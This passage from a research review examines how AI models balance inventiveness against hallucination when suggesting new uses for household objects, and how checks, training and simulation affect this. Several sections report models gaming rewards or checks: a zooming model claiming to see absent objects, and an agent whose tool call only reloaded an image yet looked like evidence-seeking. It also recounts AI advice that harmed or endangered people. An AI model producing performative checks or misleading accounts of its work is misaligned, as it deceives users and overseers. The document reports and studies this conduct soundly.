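None of the methods had much effect on a stricter measure, which for the programming problems required correct code that obeyed the ban.

The first result is the most interesting for repurposing, because writing questions about a draft is a form of checking. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the questions lead a model to consider other solutions instead of settling on its first, but they didn't test this explanation. Their novelty score for code also counts any technique missing from a set of human solutions, even if the program doesn't work, so some of the gain could come from programs that fail. They report no hallucination rates and rely on earlier evidence that the methods reduce errors.

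In *FlexAC*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured both hallucination and creativity in multimodal models. For hallucination, they calculated the share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the image. For creativity, they asked the models for nouns unrelated to an image and scored how far the nouns were from it in meaning. They tested three existing methods. Ha-DPO trains a model to prefer accurate descriptions, VAF strengthens the signal from the image, and VCD adjusts the model's word choices by contrasting its predictions.

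| Method | Model | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 → 36.8 | 86.89 → 85.11 |
| VAF | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 → 47.8 | 86.89 → 86.79 |
| VAF | Qwen-VL | 40.6 → 38.0 | 84.85 → 84.95 |
| VAF | DeepSeek-VL2 | 32.6 → 32.0 | 84.54 → 84.61 |
| VCD | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 → 51.0 | 86.89 → 86.83 |
| VCD | Qwen-VL | 40.6 → 42.0 | 84.85 → 83.69 |
| VCD | DeepSeek-VL2 | 32.6 → 36.6 | 84.54 → 84.62 |

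The largest drop in hallucination came with the largest drop in creativity, as the trade-off view predicts. The other rows show no consistent pattern. VAF reduced hallucination slightly in all three models and barely changed their creativity, while VCD made Qwen-VL less creative without making its descriptions more accurate on this measure. Together with the results from Banerjee and colleagues, this suggests that how much creativity a model loses depends on the method.

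### Changing creativity inside a model

The strongest evidence for a trade-off between creativity and accuracy comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity while it writes. Yuan and colleagues recorded how LLaVA-1.5's activity differed between accurate descriptions and descriptions that mentioned absent objects. They then added varying amounts of that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects rose from about 39 to 54 per cent, and the creativity score rose from about 83 to 88.

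That creativity score is higher when the nouns are unrelated to the picture, so a model could do better by attending less to the image. This is the wrong kind of creativity for someone who needs a use for an object in a photograph. Yuan and colleagues also tested creative writing about images, scoring quality and faithfulness to the picture separately. A more developed version of their method raised Qwen-VL's creative quality score well above its starting point and its faithfulness score slightly, from 6.10 to 6.25. The trade-off didn't appear on this test, which checked the writing against the picture.

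In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied two small text models from 2024. They disabled one small component at a time, replacing its output with its average value, and ranked the components by how much the creativity of the model's stories fell. They then disabled each of the top ten while the model answered factual questions. For several of the ten, this improved accuracy clearly more than disabling randomly chosen components did.

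In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues found the difference in the models' internal activity between writing unusual stories and writing plain ones, and shifted the activity along that direction while the models answered trivia questions. From the strongest shift away from creativity to the strongest shift towards it, accuracy fell from 54.2 to 44.0 per cent in one model and from 50.0 to 33.8 per cent in the other. Shifting away from creativity made the models more accurate than they were without any shift, so the intervention wasn't simply disrupting them.

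Pushing the models towards creativity also raised their scores on the Alternative Uses Test, from 19.29 to 28.57 in the Llama model but only from 10.08 to 10.51 in the Qwen model. Glazer and colleagues don't describe checking whether the extra uses would work.

These experiments show cause and effect, since changing one thing inside a model changed both scores. But a wrong trivia answer is a different kind of error from an invented blade. The familiar answer to a trivia question is often right, so drawing a model towards familiar answers should help. Finding a substitute tool can require moving away from them. In the hot cake question from Gjerde and colleagues, the objects most closely associated with the missing oven mittens were the unsuitable ones. Pushing a model away from creativity might therefore improve its trivia answers but make it worse at repurposing objects.

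The results also contradict Whiteboard less directly than it may seem. Better models could be both more imaginative and more accurate than weaker ones, even if pushing any one model towards novelty makes it less accurate. Similarly, newer cars can be both faster and safer than older ones, although driving any car faster makes it less safe.

The two sides also measure different things. The story score in Glazer and colleagues' second experiment rises when consecutive sentences differ in meaning, so a disjointed story can score well. Whiteboard deducts credit for novelty that lacks support. A trade-off is easier to find with a measure that ignores support than with one that requires it. For repurposing, the relevant measure is the number of unusual uses that would work with the object at hand, which none of these experiments counted.

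### What would settle the causal question?

Tang and colleagues say that a causal account would need further training that selectively reduces one kind of imagination or hallucination. For household objects, researchers could train two versions of the same multimodal model. They would train one to stop asserting parts and attributes that a picture doesn't support, and give the other the same amount of unrelated training as a control. Both versions would then suggest uses for objects neither had seen, and people would test those uses with the real objects.

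The versions should each give the same number of ideas, because a model can hallucinate less by writing less. When Yuan and colleagues used their method to make Qwen-VL more accurate, the share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 40.6 to 19.2 per cent. But the descriptions became about a fifth shorter, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 71.7 to 62.5 per cent.

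Researchers could also test whether the link inside a model can be broken. Glazer and colleagues found that the creativity direction was similar to the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones. The cosine similarity was 0.74 in one model and 0.69 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If *c* is the creativity direction and *h* is the hallucination direction, scaled to a length of 1, the part of *c* that has nothing to do with *h* is:

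c′ = c − (c · h) h

*c′* keeps about 67 per cent of the length of *c* at a similarity of 0.74 and about 72 per cent at 0.69, so much of the creativity direction lies outside the overlap. Researchers could push a model along *c′* alone and count its workable unusual uses and its invented attributes. If only the workable uses increased, creativity and hallucination would be separable in that model. If removing the overlap also removed the gain in workable uses, the trade-off view would have much better support than it has now.

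## Can models be taught to check before they propose?

The simplest way to get a model to check its ideas is to tell it to. In the MacGyver comparison described earlier, Qian and colleagues used a structured prompt that made GPT-4.1 mini list parts and properties first. This raised the average score for physical grounding by only 0.1 points out of 5. When GPT-5.2, the judge, compared the structured and plain answers to each of the 100 problems directly, it rated the structured answer as better grounded 47 times and the plain answer 41 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

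The effect on creativity is less clear. In this text version, the structured answers scored worse for creative reasoning, and Qian and colleagues suggest that a fixed procedure may restrict the search for ideas. But when they repeated the comparison with pictures, the structured prompt improved creativity. The text version had already named the tools, while the picture version left out of its written problem anything the picture could show. Listing the tools may therefore have helped the model notice objects in the picture that it would otherwise have missed.

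Unlike the plain prompt, the structured prompt in the picture version also asked for a short summary of the solution's novelty and practicality. If the judge read that summary, the same idea may have looked more creative. With one small model and 100 problems, neither result is conclusive.

### Other changes that need no training

Qian and colleagues also tried structured reasoning with eight models on about 1,400 of their own text tasks. They compared it with the standard setting, where the model gets every description at once, and the interactive setting, where it has to request them. The figures are the percentages of tasks in which the model chose the right object and part.

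| Model | Standard | Structured reasoning | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.0 | 12.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 12.0 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.9 | 25.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.4 | 23.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.1 | 15.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.5 | 23.0 | 4.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.4 |

Structured reasoning helped Llama and Ministral by three or four points and made little difference to the other models. Qian and colleagues think a model often settles on an object early, and the structure then leads it to elaborate on that choice instead of comparing alternatives.

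Every model did much worse in the interactive setting. Most requested only a few descriptions before answering, but requesting more didn't solve the problem. Llama-3-70B took 7.9 turns on average, yet in 68 per cent of the tasks where it got both the object and the part wrong, it had read the description of the right object.

Raising the temperature was no more help. Qian and colleagues compared the usual deterministic setting with temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Higher temperatures generally lowered the Qwen models' scores and raised GPT-5.2's slightly. The smaller models more often named objects or parts that weren't in the scene.

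### Building examples of a careful search

Since instructions did so little, Qian and colleagues tried training. They built 868 new picture tasks that shared no scenes, objects or parts with the 333 test tasks, and created an example of a thorough search for each.

The searches follow an "exploration stack", an ordered list of things to inspect in which the top item always comes next. A function J(e, p) controls which parts go on the list. It equals 1 if the researchers' knowledge base records that part *p* of object *e* has an affordance similar or relevant to the one the task needs, and 0 otherwise. The search then runs as follows:

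1. Look at the room and put the objects on the stack, with the most promising first.
2. Inspect the top object, remove it, and add its parts for which J = 1.
3. Inspect each of those parts, remove it, and record whether its attributes meet the task's requirements.
4. When the stack is empty, compare the parts that passed and choose one.

For the taped box, the stack might start with a key, a bank card and a pen. The search would inspect the key and replace it with its toothed edge and its tip, leaving out the round head because it isn't useful for cutting. It would go through both parts before moving on to the bank card. It never inspects anything twice, and it can't stop at the first plausible idea.

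At each step of a search, GPT-5.4 wrote three responses, each with some reasoning and an action. The first was grounded in the recorded attributes and, where necessary, the gold answer. The second was deliberately ungrounded and also had to avoid the gold answer. For the third, ordinary response, GPT-5.4 had only the information a model would have during a test, so any mistakes were natural ones. Only the grounded response determined what the search inspected next, so mistakes in the other two didn't carry forward.

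The grounded responses have a weakness as examples of checking. When the search reached the gold part, the instructions required GPT-5.4 to conclude that the part would work and to write as if it had figured this out from the task and the picture. The attributes it cited came from the knowledge base, so the reasoning had real support. But the conclusion was set in advance, so a model that learns from these responses could learn to write convincing checks that don't affect its conclusions.

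### Training in two stages

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Qian and colleagues used only the grounded ones. For a single search, the model minimises

L_SFT = −Σ_t log π_θ(r_t⁺ | c_t)

Here c_t is the context at turn *t* (the task, the current picture and what has happened so far), r_t⁺ is the grounded response, and π_θ(r_t⁺ | c_t) is the probability that the model gives that response. θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The loss falls as the grounded responses become more probable, but it does not directly penalise an invented blade.

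The second stage, direct preference optimisation, adds that penalty by comparing a preferred response with a rejected one in the same context. The loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(r⁺ | c) / π_ref(r⁺ | c)) − β log(π_θ(r⁻ | c) / π_ref(r⁻ | c)) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- *c* is the context, without the hidden guidance that GPT-5.4 received.
- r⁺ is the preferred, grounded response, and r⁻ is the rejected one, either ordinary or deliberately ungrounded.
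- π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before this stage.
- β sets how much a given change in probability counts. Qian and colleagues used 0.1.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over the training pairs, of which there were 5,000.

Suppose the model has inspected the key and must now answer. The preferred response is to drag the toothed edge along the tape because the edge is thin and rigid. The rejected response is to use the key's head because it supposedly hides a small blade. The reference model gives these responses log-probabilities of −40 and −38 respectively, so the fabricated response has a slightly higher log-probability.

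At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training then moves the log-probabilities to −35 and −48, the preferred response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 10. The value inside σ is now 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the loss falls to about 0.20. The model now gives the toothed-edge response a much higher probability than the rejected one.

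The loss applies to the whole response and doesn't single out "hides a small blade" as the faulty phrase. The deliberately ungrounded responses also differed from the grounded ones in other ways, because GPT-5.4 was told to skip some of the parts, keep the final advice vague and prefer a part other than the gold one. A model could therefore reduce the loss partly by writing in more detail, or by learning which kinds of part tend to be correct.

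Qian and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed in both stages, so any improvement had to come from how the rest of the model used the encoded picture and the text.

### How much did training help?

Qian and colleagues trained the two small Qwen3-VL models from the household cases, which have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Combining the two stages worked far better than using either alone.

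| Model and training | Right object and part (%) | Turns per task | Different parts inspected per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 15.6 | 18.9 | 4.4 |
| 4B, fine-tuning only | 20.4 | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| 4B, preferences only (ordinary rejected responses) | 20.1 | 31.7 | 12.4 |
| 4B, preferences only (ungrounded rejected responses) | 24.0 | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| 4B, fine-tuning, then preferences (ungrounded) | 41.7 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
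| 8B, untrained | 19.2 | 13.5 | 3.8 |
| 8B, fine-tuning only | 27.3 | 15.6 | 7.7 |
| 8B, preferences only (ordinary rejected responses) | 25.8 | 18.5 | 6.4 |
| 8B, preferences only (ungrounded rejected responses) | 26.1 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| 8B, fine-tuning, then preferences (ungrounded) | 39.3 | 8.1 | 2.3 |

Both fully trained models scored about twice as high as GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task. The gain was smaller when the models had to put their reasoning inside a structured data object. In that format, the 4B model scored 38.4 per cent and the 8B model 34.5 per cent.

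Qian and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the deliberately ungrounded responses. The results for preference training alone support this for the 4B model, but the 8B model did about equally well whether the rejected responses were deliberately ungrounded or ordinary. The table also doesn't include fine-tuning followed by preference training with ordinary rejected responses, so we can't tell how much the ungrounded ones added to the best scores.

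The trained model needed fewer turns partly because it repeated itself less. The 4B model inspected the same part more than once in 46.9 per cent of tasks before training and in 9.0 per cent after both training stages.

The 8B model's physical errors also fell from 45.3 to 25.8 per cent, and its practical and safety errors disappeared. Mismatches between a part's properties and the job fell from 31.2 to 18.9 per cent. The other two kinds of physical error, invented features and parts that prove inadequate in practice, together fell from 14.1 to 6.9 per cent. This last drop is consistent with less fabrication, though it could also reflect fewer inadequate parts.

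If these are percentages of all 333 tasks, as the earlier calculation suggested, the number of physical errors fell by 65 and the number of wrong answers fell by 67. Nearly all of the improvement would then come from better physical choices.

### Did the models learn to seek evidence or to guess better?

The fully trained 4B model inspected fewer than two parts per task, down from more than four. It had inspected the right part in 86 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 92 per cent before training. Neither change is what one would expect from a model that has learned to check more. The published rates convert into these numbers of tasks, out of 333:

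| 4B model | Inspected the right part | Inspected it and chose it | Chose it without inspecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95 | 48 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 174 | 67 | 1 |
| Both stages | 124 | 119 | 20 |

On a favourable reading, the model learned to look in better places. It inspected the right part in more tasks than before, even though it inspected far fewer parts overall. About one in five of the parts it inspected was the right one, up from about one in 15. Once it had seen the right part, it almost always chose it, whereas the untrained model did so about half the time. It also inspected at least 0.8 parts per task that it didn't choose, so it wasn't just accepting the first part it saw.

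Qian and colleagues favour this reading and describe the model as more selective and decisive. *Act Wisely* (2026) reports that many open multimodal agents use their inspection tools even when they could answer directly, which is a reason to think fewer inspections can be an improvement.

The less favourable reading is that the model had mostly chosen its answer before inspecting any parts. It found the right part within one or two inspections, among dozens in the room, so it must have relied heavily on the first picture and the parts' names. A close-up of "non-slip end pads" may only have confirmed a choice the name had already suggested. Correct answers given without inspecting the part rose from 4 to 20. Only five of the model's 194 wrong answers came after it had seen the right part, so it rarely kept searching long enough to correct a bad first idea.

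A model could have learned this kind of guessing from the training tasks. They shared no objects with the test tasks, but both sets came from the same knowledge base and task-writing procedure. A model could therefore learn what sort of part tends to be the answer, such as a small accessory that people overlook.

The fine-tuned model inspected the right part in over half of the tasks but chose it in only a fifth, which suggests that too little inspection wasn't its main problem. Preference training mainly improved its choices, but the counts don't show whether the better choices depended on the close-ups. The case for evidence-seeking is stronger for the 8B model, which had inspected the right part in 95 per cent of its correct answers before training and 94 per cent after.

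Researchers could test this directly by replacing the close-up and description of the soft rubber pads with ones of hard plastic pads, keeping the name the same, and seeing whether the model still recommends putting the pads against the wall.

### When looking makes no difference

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swap in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, using models that can zoom in on part of a picture. They replaced a model's first close-up with either one that contained the object in question or a random one that didn't, then checked what the model wrote about it. One model, DeepEyes, wrote that the object was present in 98.8 per cent of the close-ups that lacked it. Another, CodeV, wrote that it was absent in 87.9 per cent of the close-ups that contained it.

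Zhao and colleagues then repeated DeepEyes' training to see how the problem developed. On a test of finding small details, the model's accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent during training. Its rate of false claims to see the object also rose, from 51.7 to 100 per cent. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model could answer many training questions without zooming, so it earned its reward whether or not it used the close-up.

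CodeV's training rewarded it for zooming in on the right place. *CodeV* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, found that other models often answered correctly after zooming in on the wrong place. The swap test suggests that a model can get better at finding the right place without getting better at using what it finds there.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, asked whether such tools let models solve problems they otherwise couldn't. They studied two agents that run code to crop or process pictures. For one agent, 93 per cent of the problems it solved with tools were also solved by at least one version without them. For the other, the figure was 96 per cent. In one example, an agent asked to identify the material of a glove wrote code that only reloaded the original picture, then answered. A model without tools got the answer right on its first try.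 A record of the agent's work would look as if it had sought evidence, although reloading the picture gave it no new information.

Inspecting a part should matter more in Qian and colleagues' benchmark, where the close-up comes with written facts about the part's material and state. But a model can also fail to use those facts, as the untrained model did when it described a blocked razor blade as unobstructed.

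### Rewarding the search for evidence

Qian and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as the next step, in which a model tries different actions and receives a score. They would reward the model for gathering information, attending to the relevant part, getting the mechanics right and answering promptly once there is enough evidence. They would penalise it for claiming unsupported affordances, repeating inspections and answering too early. They haven't tested the proposal.

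The design of the reward would matter a lot. *FaithEyes* (2026) criticises an existing scheme that pays a bonus whenever a model uses a tool and answers correctly, whether or not the resulting image helped. Under that scheme, a model could choose the key first, then look at an irrelevant part of it and still receive the bonus. *FaithEyes* instead has several agents check the images that a model gathers.

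Zhao and colleagues changed the training questions. They kept a question only if the right close-up made the current model more accurate:

accuracy with picture and close-up − accuracy with picture alone ≥ δ

Here δ is the minimum improvement needed for a question to pass. Suppose a model is asked whether a key will cut tape. It answers correctly 4 times out of 10 from a photograph of the room, and 9 times out of 10 when it also has a close-up. The difference is 0.5, so the question would pass if δ were 0.3. A question the model already gets right 9 times out of 10 from the room photograph alone would fail, because its accuracy could rise by at most 0.1. Zhao and colleagues keep measuring the difference with the latest version of the model because it improves during training.

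They also hid the relevant part of some pictures, so that the correct response was to say the question couldn't be answered. To stop the model from giving up whenever it saw a blurred patch, they made similar edits to irrelevant parts of other pictures. A version for household objects could hide the key's edge and reward the model for asking the user to look at it. The model they trained, FaithTWI, correctly judged whether the object was in the close-up 94.5 per cent of the time in the swap test. Its accuracy on the small-details test was 90.1 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for the model it started from. These questions were about what a picture shows, so we don't yet know whether the method would improve judgements about what an object can do.

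Reinforcement learning could also make a model's ideas less varied. Qian and colleagues warn that current methods often concentrate answers on a few likely ones, which helps reliability but can suppress unusual solutions. They would keep early ideas varied and apply strict checks only when the model is about to act.

### Testing a proposal by simulation or trial

A model can inspect an object accurately and still be unsure whether a proposed use would physically work. Qian and colleagues suggest adding a "physical imagination module" that predicts the result of an action before the model takes it. Robotics researchers have built systems that do part of this with simulators.

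In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model design a new tool and the movements for using it, then improved both through repeated trials in simulation before a robot used the result. Inventing a part is harmless in this setting because the researchers can make the tool to match the design, whereas someone repurposing a key has to work with the parts the key already has.

In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that already knew how to pull an object closer with a toy hockey stick and had to find a substitute among items such as crowbars, canes and a selfie stick. GPT-5.2 suggested which features of the stick might matter, such as its length and the angle of its tip. The system then changed one feature at a time in a simulator and recorded which changes made the task fail. The results gave a range of values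 that worked for each important feature, and the system looked for real objects within those ranges.

In the pulling task, the system found 90 per cent of the suitable tools, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-5.2 choosing from a picture. In the task of scooping sweets from a bowl, the system found 40 per cent and GPT-5.2 found none. The other image-based methods often ranked crowbars highly because of their shape, although crowbars were too heavy for the robot.

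Akbulut and colleagues also tried a second model as the checker. They showed it a candidate alongside the smallest and largest versions that had worked, and asked whether the candidate fell between them. The model was less accurate than a geometric comparison because it often missed small differences in angle, length or thickness, but they kept it for hollow objects, which the geometric method handled badly.

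Simulation also helped a newer model than GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the strongest. *A²-VLA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an affordance as a hypothesis that a system can test and revise. The robot learned to use a few tools for tasks such as moving a keyring between pegs, then had to do the same tasks with unfamiliar tools. In one simulated test, the system chose a hook-shaped region of a new tool, but the ring slid off because the region tilted forward. The system then revised the position and angle until the ring stayed on.

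GPT-6 Astra's direct guesses about which region to use, and how, succeeded in 37.8 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 86.1 per cent for the full system. The system reached about 62 per cent before its six rounds of revision, so the revisions account for roughly half of the gain. The rest came from earlier steps, including learning from the familiar tools.

The simulated score overstates the system's ability, because the system had practised in the same kind of simulation. On a real robot with unfamiliar tools, it succeeded 22.0 per cent of the time without the simulated revisions and 35.3 per cent with them. Even when people supplied the affordances, the robot succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from carrying out the movement, which would be less of a problem for a person following a model's advice.

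A simulator also needs the right object properties. Akbulut and colleagues left out friction because estimating it reliably requires handling the object. Their simulations were also wrong about a toy shoe, which bent, and a metal spoon, whose weight was unevenly distributed. If a model assumed that the hollow resin bookend was solid bronze, a simulation would show it holding the door open and seem to confirm the mistake. The robot in the pulling task avoided this kind of error by lifting each tool to measure its weight, and it stopped if the tool was too heavy.

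## When should a model be free to invent?

Checks, training and simulation all tie a model's ideas more closely to a real object, but some requests don't call for that. A novelist may want a key that opens every door in a city, and it only has to work in the story. A request's licence is what it allows the model to make up, whether the user states this or implies it.

How freely a model should invent also depends on what could happen if someone acts on the answer. Requests that invite invention usually carry little risk, but not always. In December 2021 the BBC reported that a ten-year-old girl had asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a challenge. Alexa, which had found the challenge on the web, told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Her mother was there, and the girl came to no harm. A model can normally be inventive when asked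 for a game, but a game that a child will play with a live socket needs as much care as advice about wiring.

### One key and four requests

Suppose four people send a model the same photograph of a door key with a toothed edge and a solid head.

The first user wants a short story about the key. The model can give it a folding blade, a curse or a murdered owner. The blade is no longer a hallucination, because it is now judged against the world of the story instead of the photograph. The model still has to respect the facts the user has set. If the user has written that the lock is rusted shut, the key can't simply turn in it. Whiteboard's support check likewise tested stories against the facts in the prompt.

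The second person wants twenty things to do with the key, as wild as possible. The model can suggest melting it down with a thousand others to cast a bell, or grinding its head into a blade. Both ideas are impractical, but neither misdescribes the key. "Use the blade in the head" misdescribes it, because the head has no blade, and is also unimaginative, because blades are made for cutting. So in a brainstorm the model can invent any use for the object, or any change to it, as long as it describes the object as it is. If the user asks for a better key design instead, the model can also invent the key's attributes, because the user wants new ones and someone can make a key to match.

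The third person has a taped box and wants to know what to do. The model can still suggest an unusual use, but its advice can depend only on properties it has observed or soundly inferred. It can include a conjecture if it also tells the person how to check that conjecture.

Even an outright fabrication may do little harm if the user can recognize it as false. Someone told to unfold a blade from a key will look at the key, find no blade and think less of the model. Inventions are more dangerous when they concern properties the user can't see, such as whether a glass jar will survive boiling water.

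The fourth person tells a household robot to open the box with whatever is on the table. Nobody reads the plan before the robot acts, so nobody can notice the missing blade. The robot might pry at the solid head until the key bends, or press so hard that it damages the box's contents. Its model can consider any number of strange ideas while planning, since they do no harm until the arm moves. But the robot has to test the conjectures itself, starting with checks that can't break anything, such as looking at the key from the other side.

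### Does early criticism narrow the search?

A model should have wide freedom to invent when it writes fiction, and also when it takes a version of the Alternative Uses Test that allows impractical answers. If it suggests using a key to anchor a toy boat in a hurricane, it has followed the instructions, and it would be unfair to count the idea as a hallucination.

For practical problems, the argument for letting a model invent is that judging ideas too early discards good ones along with bad ones. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, made deferred judgement one of its main rules in *Applied Imagination* (1953). A bad idea can also lead to a good one, as when someone who imagines a blade in a key might then think of the metal strip on a box of cling film, which is sharp.

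In 1959, Arnold Meadow, Sidney Parnes and Hayne Reese tested the rule by asking people for new uses for a broom and a wire coat hanger, a task very close to repurposing. People given brainstorming instructions produced more good ideas, judged on both uniqueness and value, than people who expected a penalty for bad ones. However, the participants had taken a course in creative problem-solving, which could have taught them to make good use of those instructions. A penalty is also harsher than ordinary criticism.

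Later evidence is less favourable to Osborn. *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2004) compared groups told not to criticise with groups told to debate and even criticise each other's ideas. The experiment was run in the United States and France, and the debating groups generally did better. So criticism doesn't have to narrow a search, at least when people expect it and can answer it.

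Someone who lists forty uses for a key also has to choose one, and a longer list doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe (2006) found in *Productivity Is Not Enough* that people who generated ideas alone came up with more than people who worked in groups, but didn't select better ones.

It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to AI models. People in a group may hold ideas back for fear of looking foolish, and there is little reason to expect the same of a model. A model could still narrow its search in other ways, such as by elaborating on the first idea it writes down. The earlier experiments with structured prompts and with questions that verify a draft gave mixed results on this.

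A better reason to ask a model for many ideas is that its answers vary so much, and the first is unlikely to be exceptional. Haase and colleagues found that the same model, given the same prompt, could produce anything from a below-average idea to an original one. Only 0.28 per cent of the models' responses reached the level of the top tenth of human responses.

More ideas won't help if the model can't identify which ones fit the object. Qian and colleagues conclude that in many failures on their image benchmark, the models had candidate ideas but didn't keep up a search that tied those ideas to the evidence. Broad freedom to invent is therefore less valuable for repurposing household objects than for writing a novel.

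### When people act on a bad suggestion

In the clearest documented case of injury, a 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks. Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk described the case in 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*.

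The doctors didn't have the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't tell exactly what it had written or whether it had included a warning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answers included bromide. The reply mentioned that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as certain kinds of cleaning, so the suggestion may have contained no invented facts. It resembles the razor blade in the overflow slot, where a real property of the object was wrong for the job. The man could not easily have noticed the problem, because sodium bromide is a white solid that tastes salty. Asking about the purpose would have been more useful here than checking whether the claim was true.

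Two other cases show how easily invention that is acceptable in one setting can be repeated in another where it isn't. In May 2024 the BBC reported that Google's AI-written search summaries had told people to use non-toxic glue to keep cheese on a pizza, an idea that appeared to come from a Reddit comment. Another summary recommended eating one rock a day, advice that appeared to come from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The original writers were free to invent these things, and their readers would have taken them as jokes, but Google's system repeated the claims to people who had asked for facts.

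The second case is a meal planner from the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave, which used AI to turn leftover ingredients into recipes. *The Guardian* reported on it in August 2023. Some users, probably as a joke, entered household products that weren't food, and the planner gave them a recipe for a mixture that would give off chlorine gas, described as a refreshing drink. The supermarket complained that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately. That may be true, but the recipe appeared in the same cheerful format as one for soup, with no warning for anyone who had entered the ingredients in earnest.

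The news reports on the glue and the chlorine recipe describe no injuries, and we can't tell from one poisoned man how often such advice does harm. Many people have presumably ignored bad suggestions or found them funny. But the cases show that some people act on what they read, and that a confident tone does little to help them decide when they shouldn't.

### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

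Readers who can't test an idea can judge whether it is new more easily than whether it would work. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied this with research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025). They had 49 researchers write proposals on topics in language processing and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, generate proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a similar style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

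On a ten-point scale, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. For feasibility, the AI proposals averaged 6.34 and the human ones 6.61, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI's apparent advantage in novelty came after Si and colleagues had the model write 4,000 ideas for each topic, only about 200 of which were distinct.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing it up. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

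Si and colleagues' findings aren't direct evidence about hallucination, because a research idea can fail without containing a false claim, and the study didn't count invented facts. But they suggest that an expert's opinion of a proposal is a poor substitute for a trial. Household ideas are much easier to test, since trying a key on the corner of some tape takes a few seconds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

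Both companies have published honesty rules that leave room for invention. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). Under the October 2025 edition, a model must not by default mislead anyone by stating something false or withholding something that would change the user's understanding. Only an explicit instruction can override this.

In one of the edition's examples, someone writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies a false unemployment rate. OpenAI approves of this answer because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". For the same reason, its rules on accuracy allow a model to say untrue things in situations such as creative writing, role play and counterfactual reasoning.

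Brainstorming isn't on that short list, although the list isn't meant to be complete. OpenAI discusses brainstorming in a separate section on creativity, which encourages models to take some risks and look for unexpected connections, but not at the expense of truthfulness, clarity or usefulness. This fits the second of the four requests, where the model can take risks with the uses it proposes but should stay accurate about the key itself.

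Asking whether someone expects a claim to be true is a good test partly because it can apply to single claims. Someone who asks for wild ideas doesn't expect every use to be sensible, but probably does expect "your key has a hollow head" to be true. The test is weaker when other people may read the text. A satirist knows that the unemployment rate in their piece is false, but a search engine may later show it to someone who doesn't. OpenAI includes third parties among those a model shouldn't mislead, but a model has little control over who sees a joke later or how it is presented to them.

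The same edition has an example close to household advice, in which a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts both answering that it looks like ibuprofen and refusing outright as violations. The approved response is to admit that the label is hard to read and ask for the name of the medicine. Another rule is to leave out uncertain details that aren't essential. A model that followed it would not describe the door key as hardened steel when the user only needs a toothed edge.

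OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the new edition's five values is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

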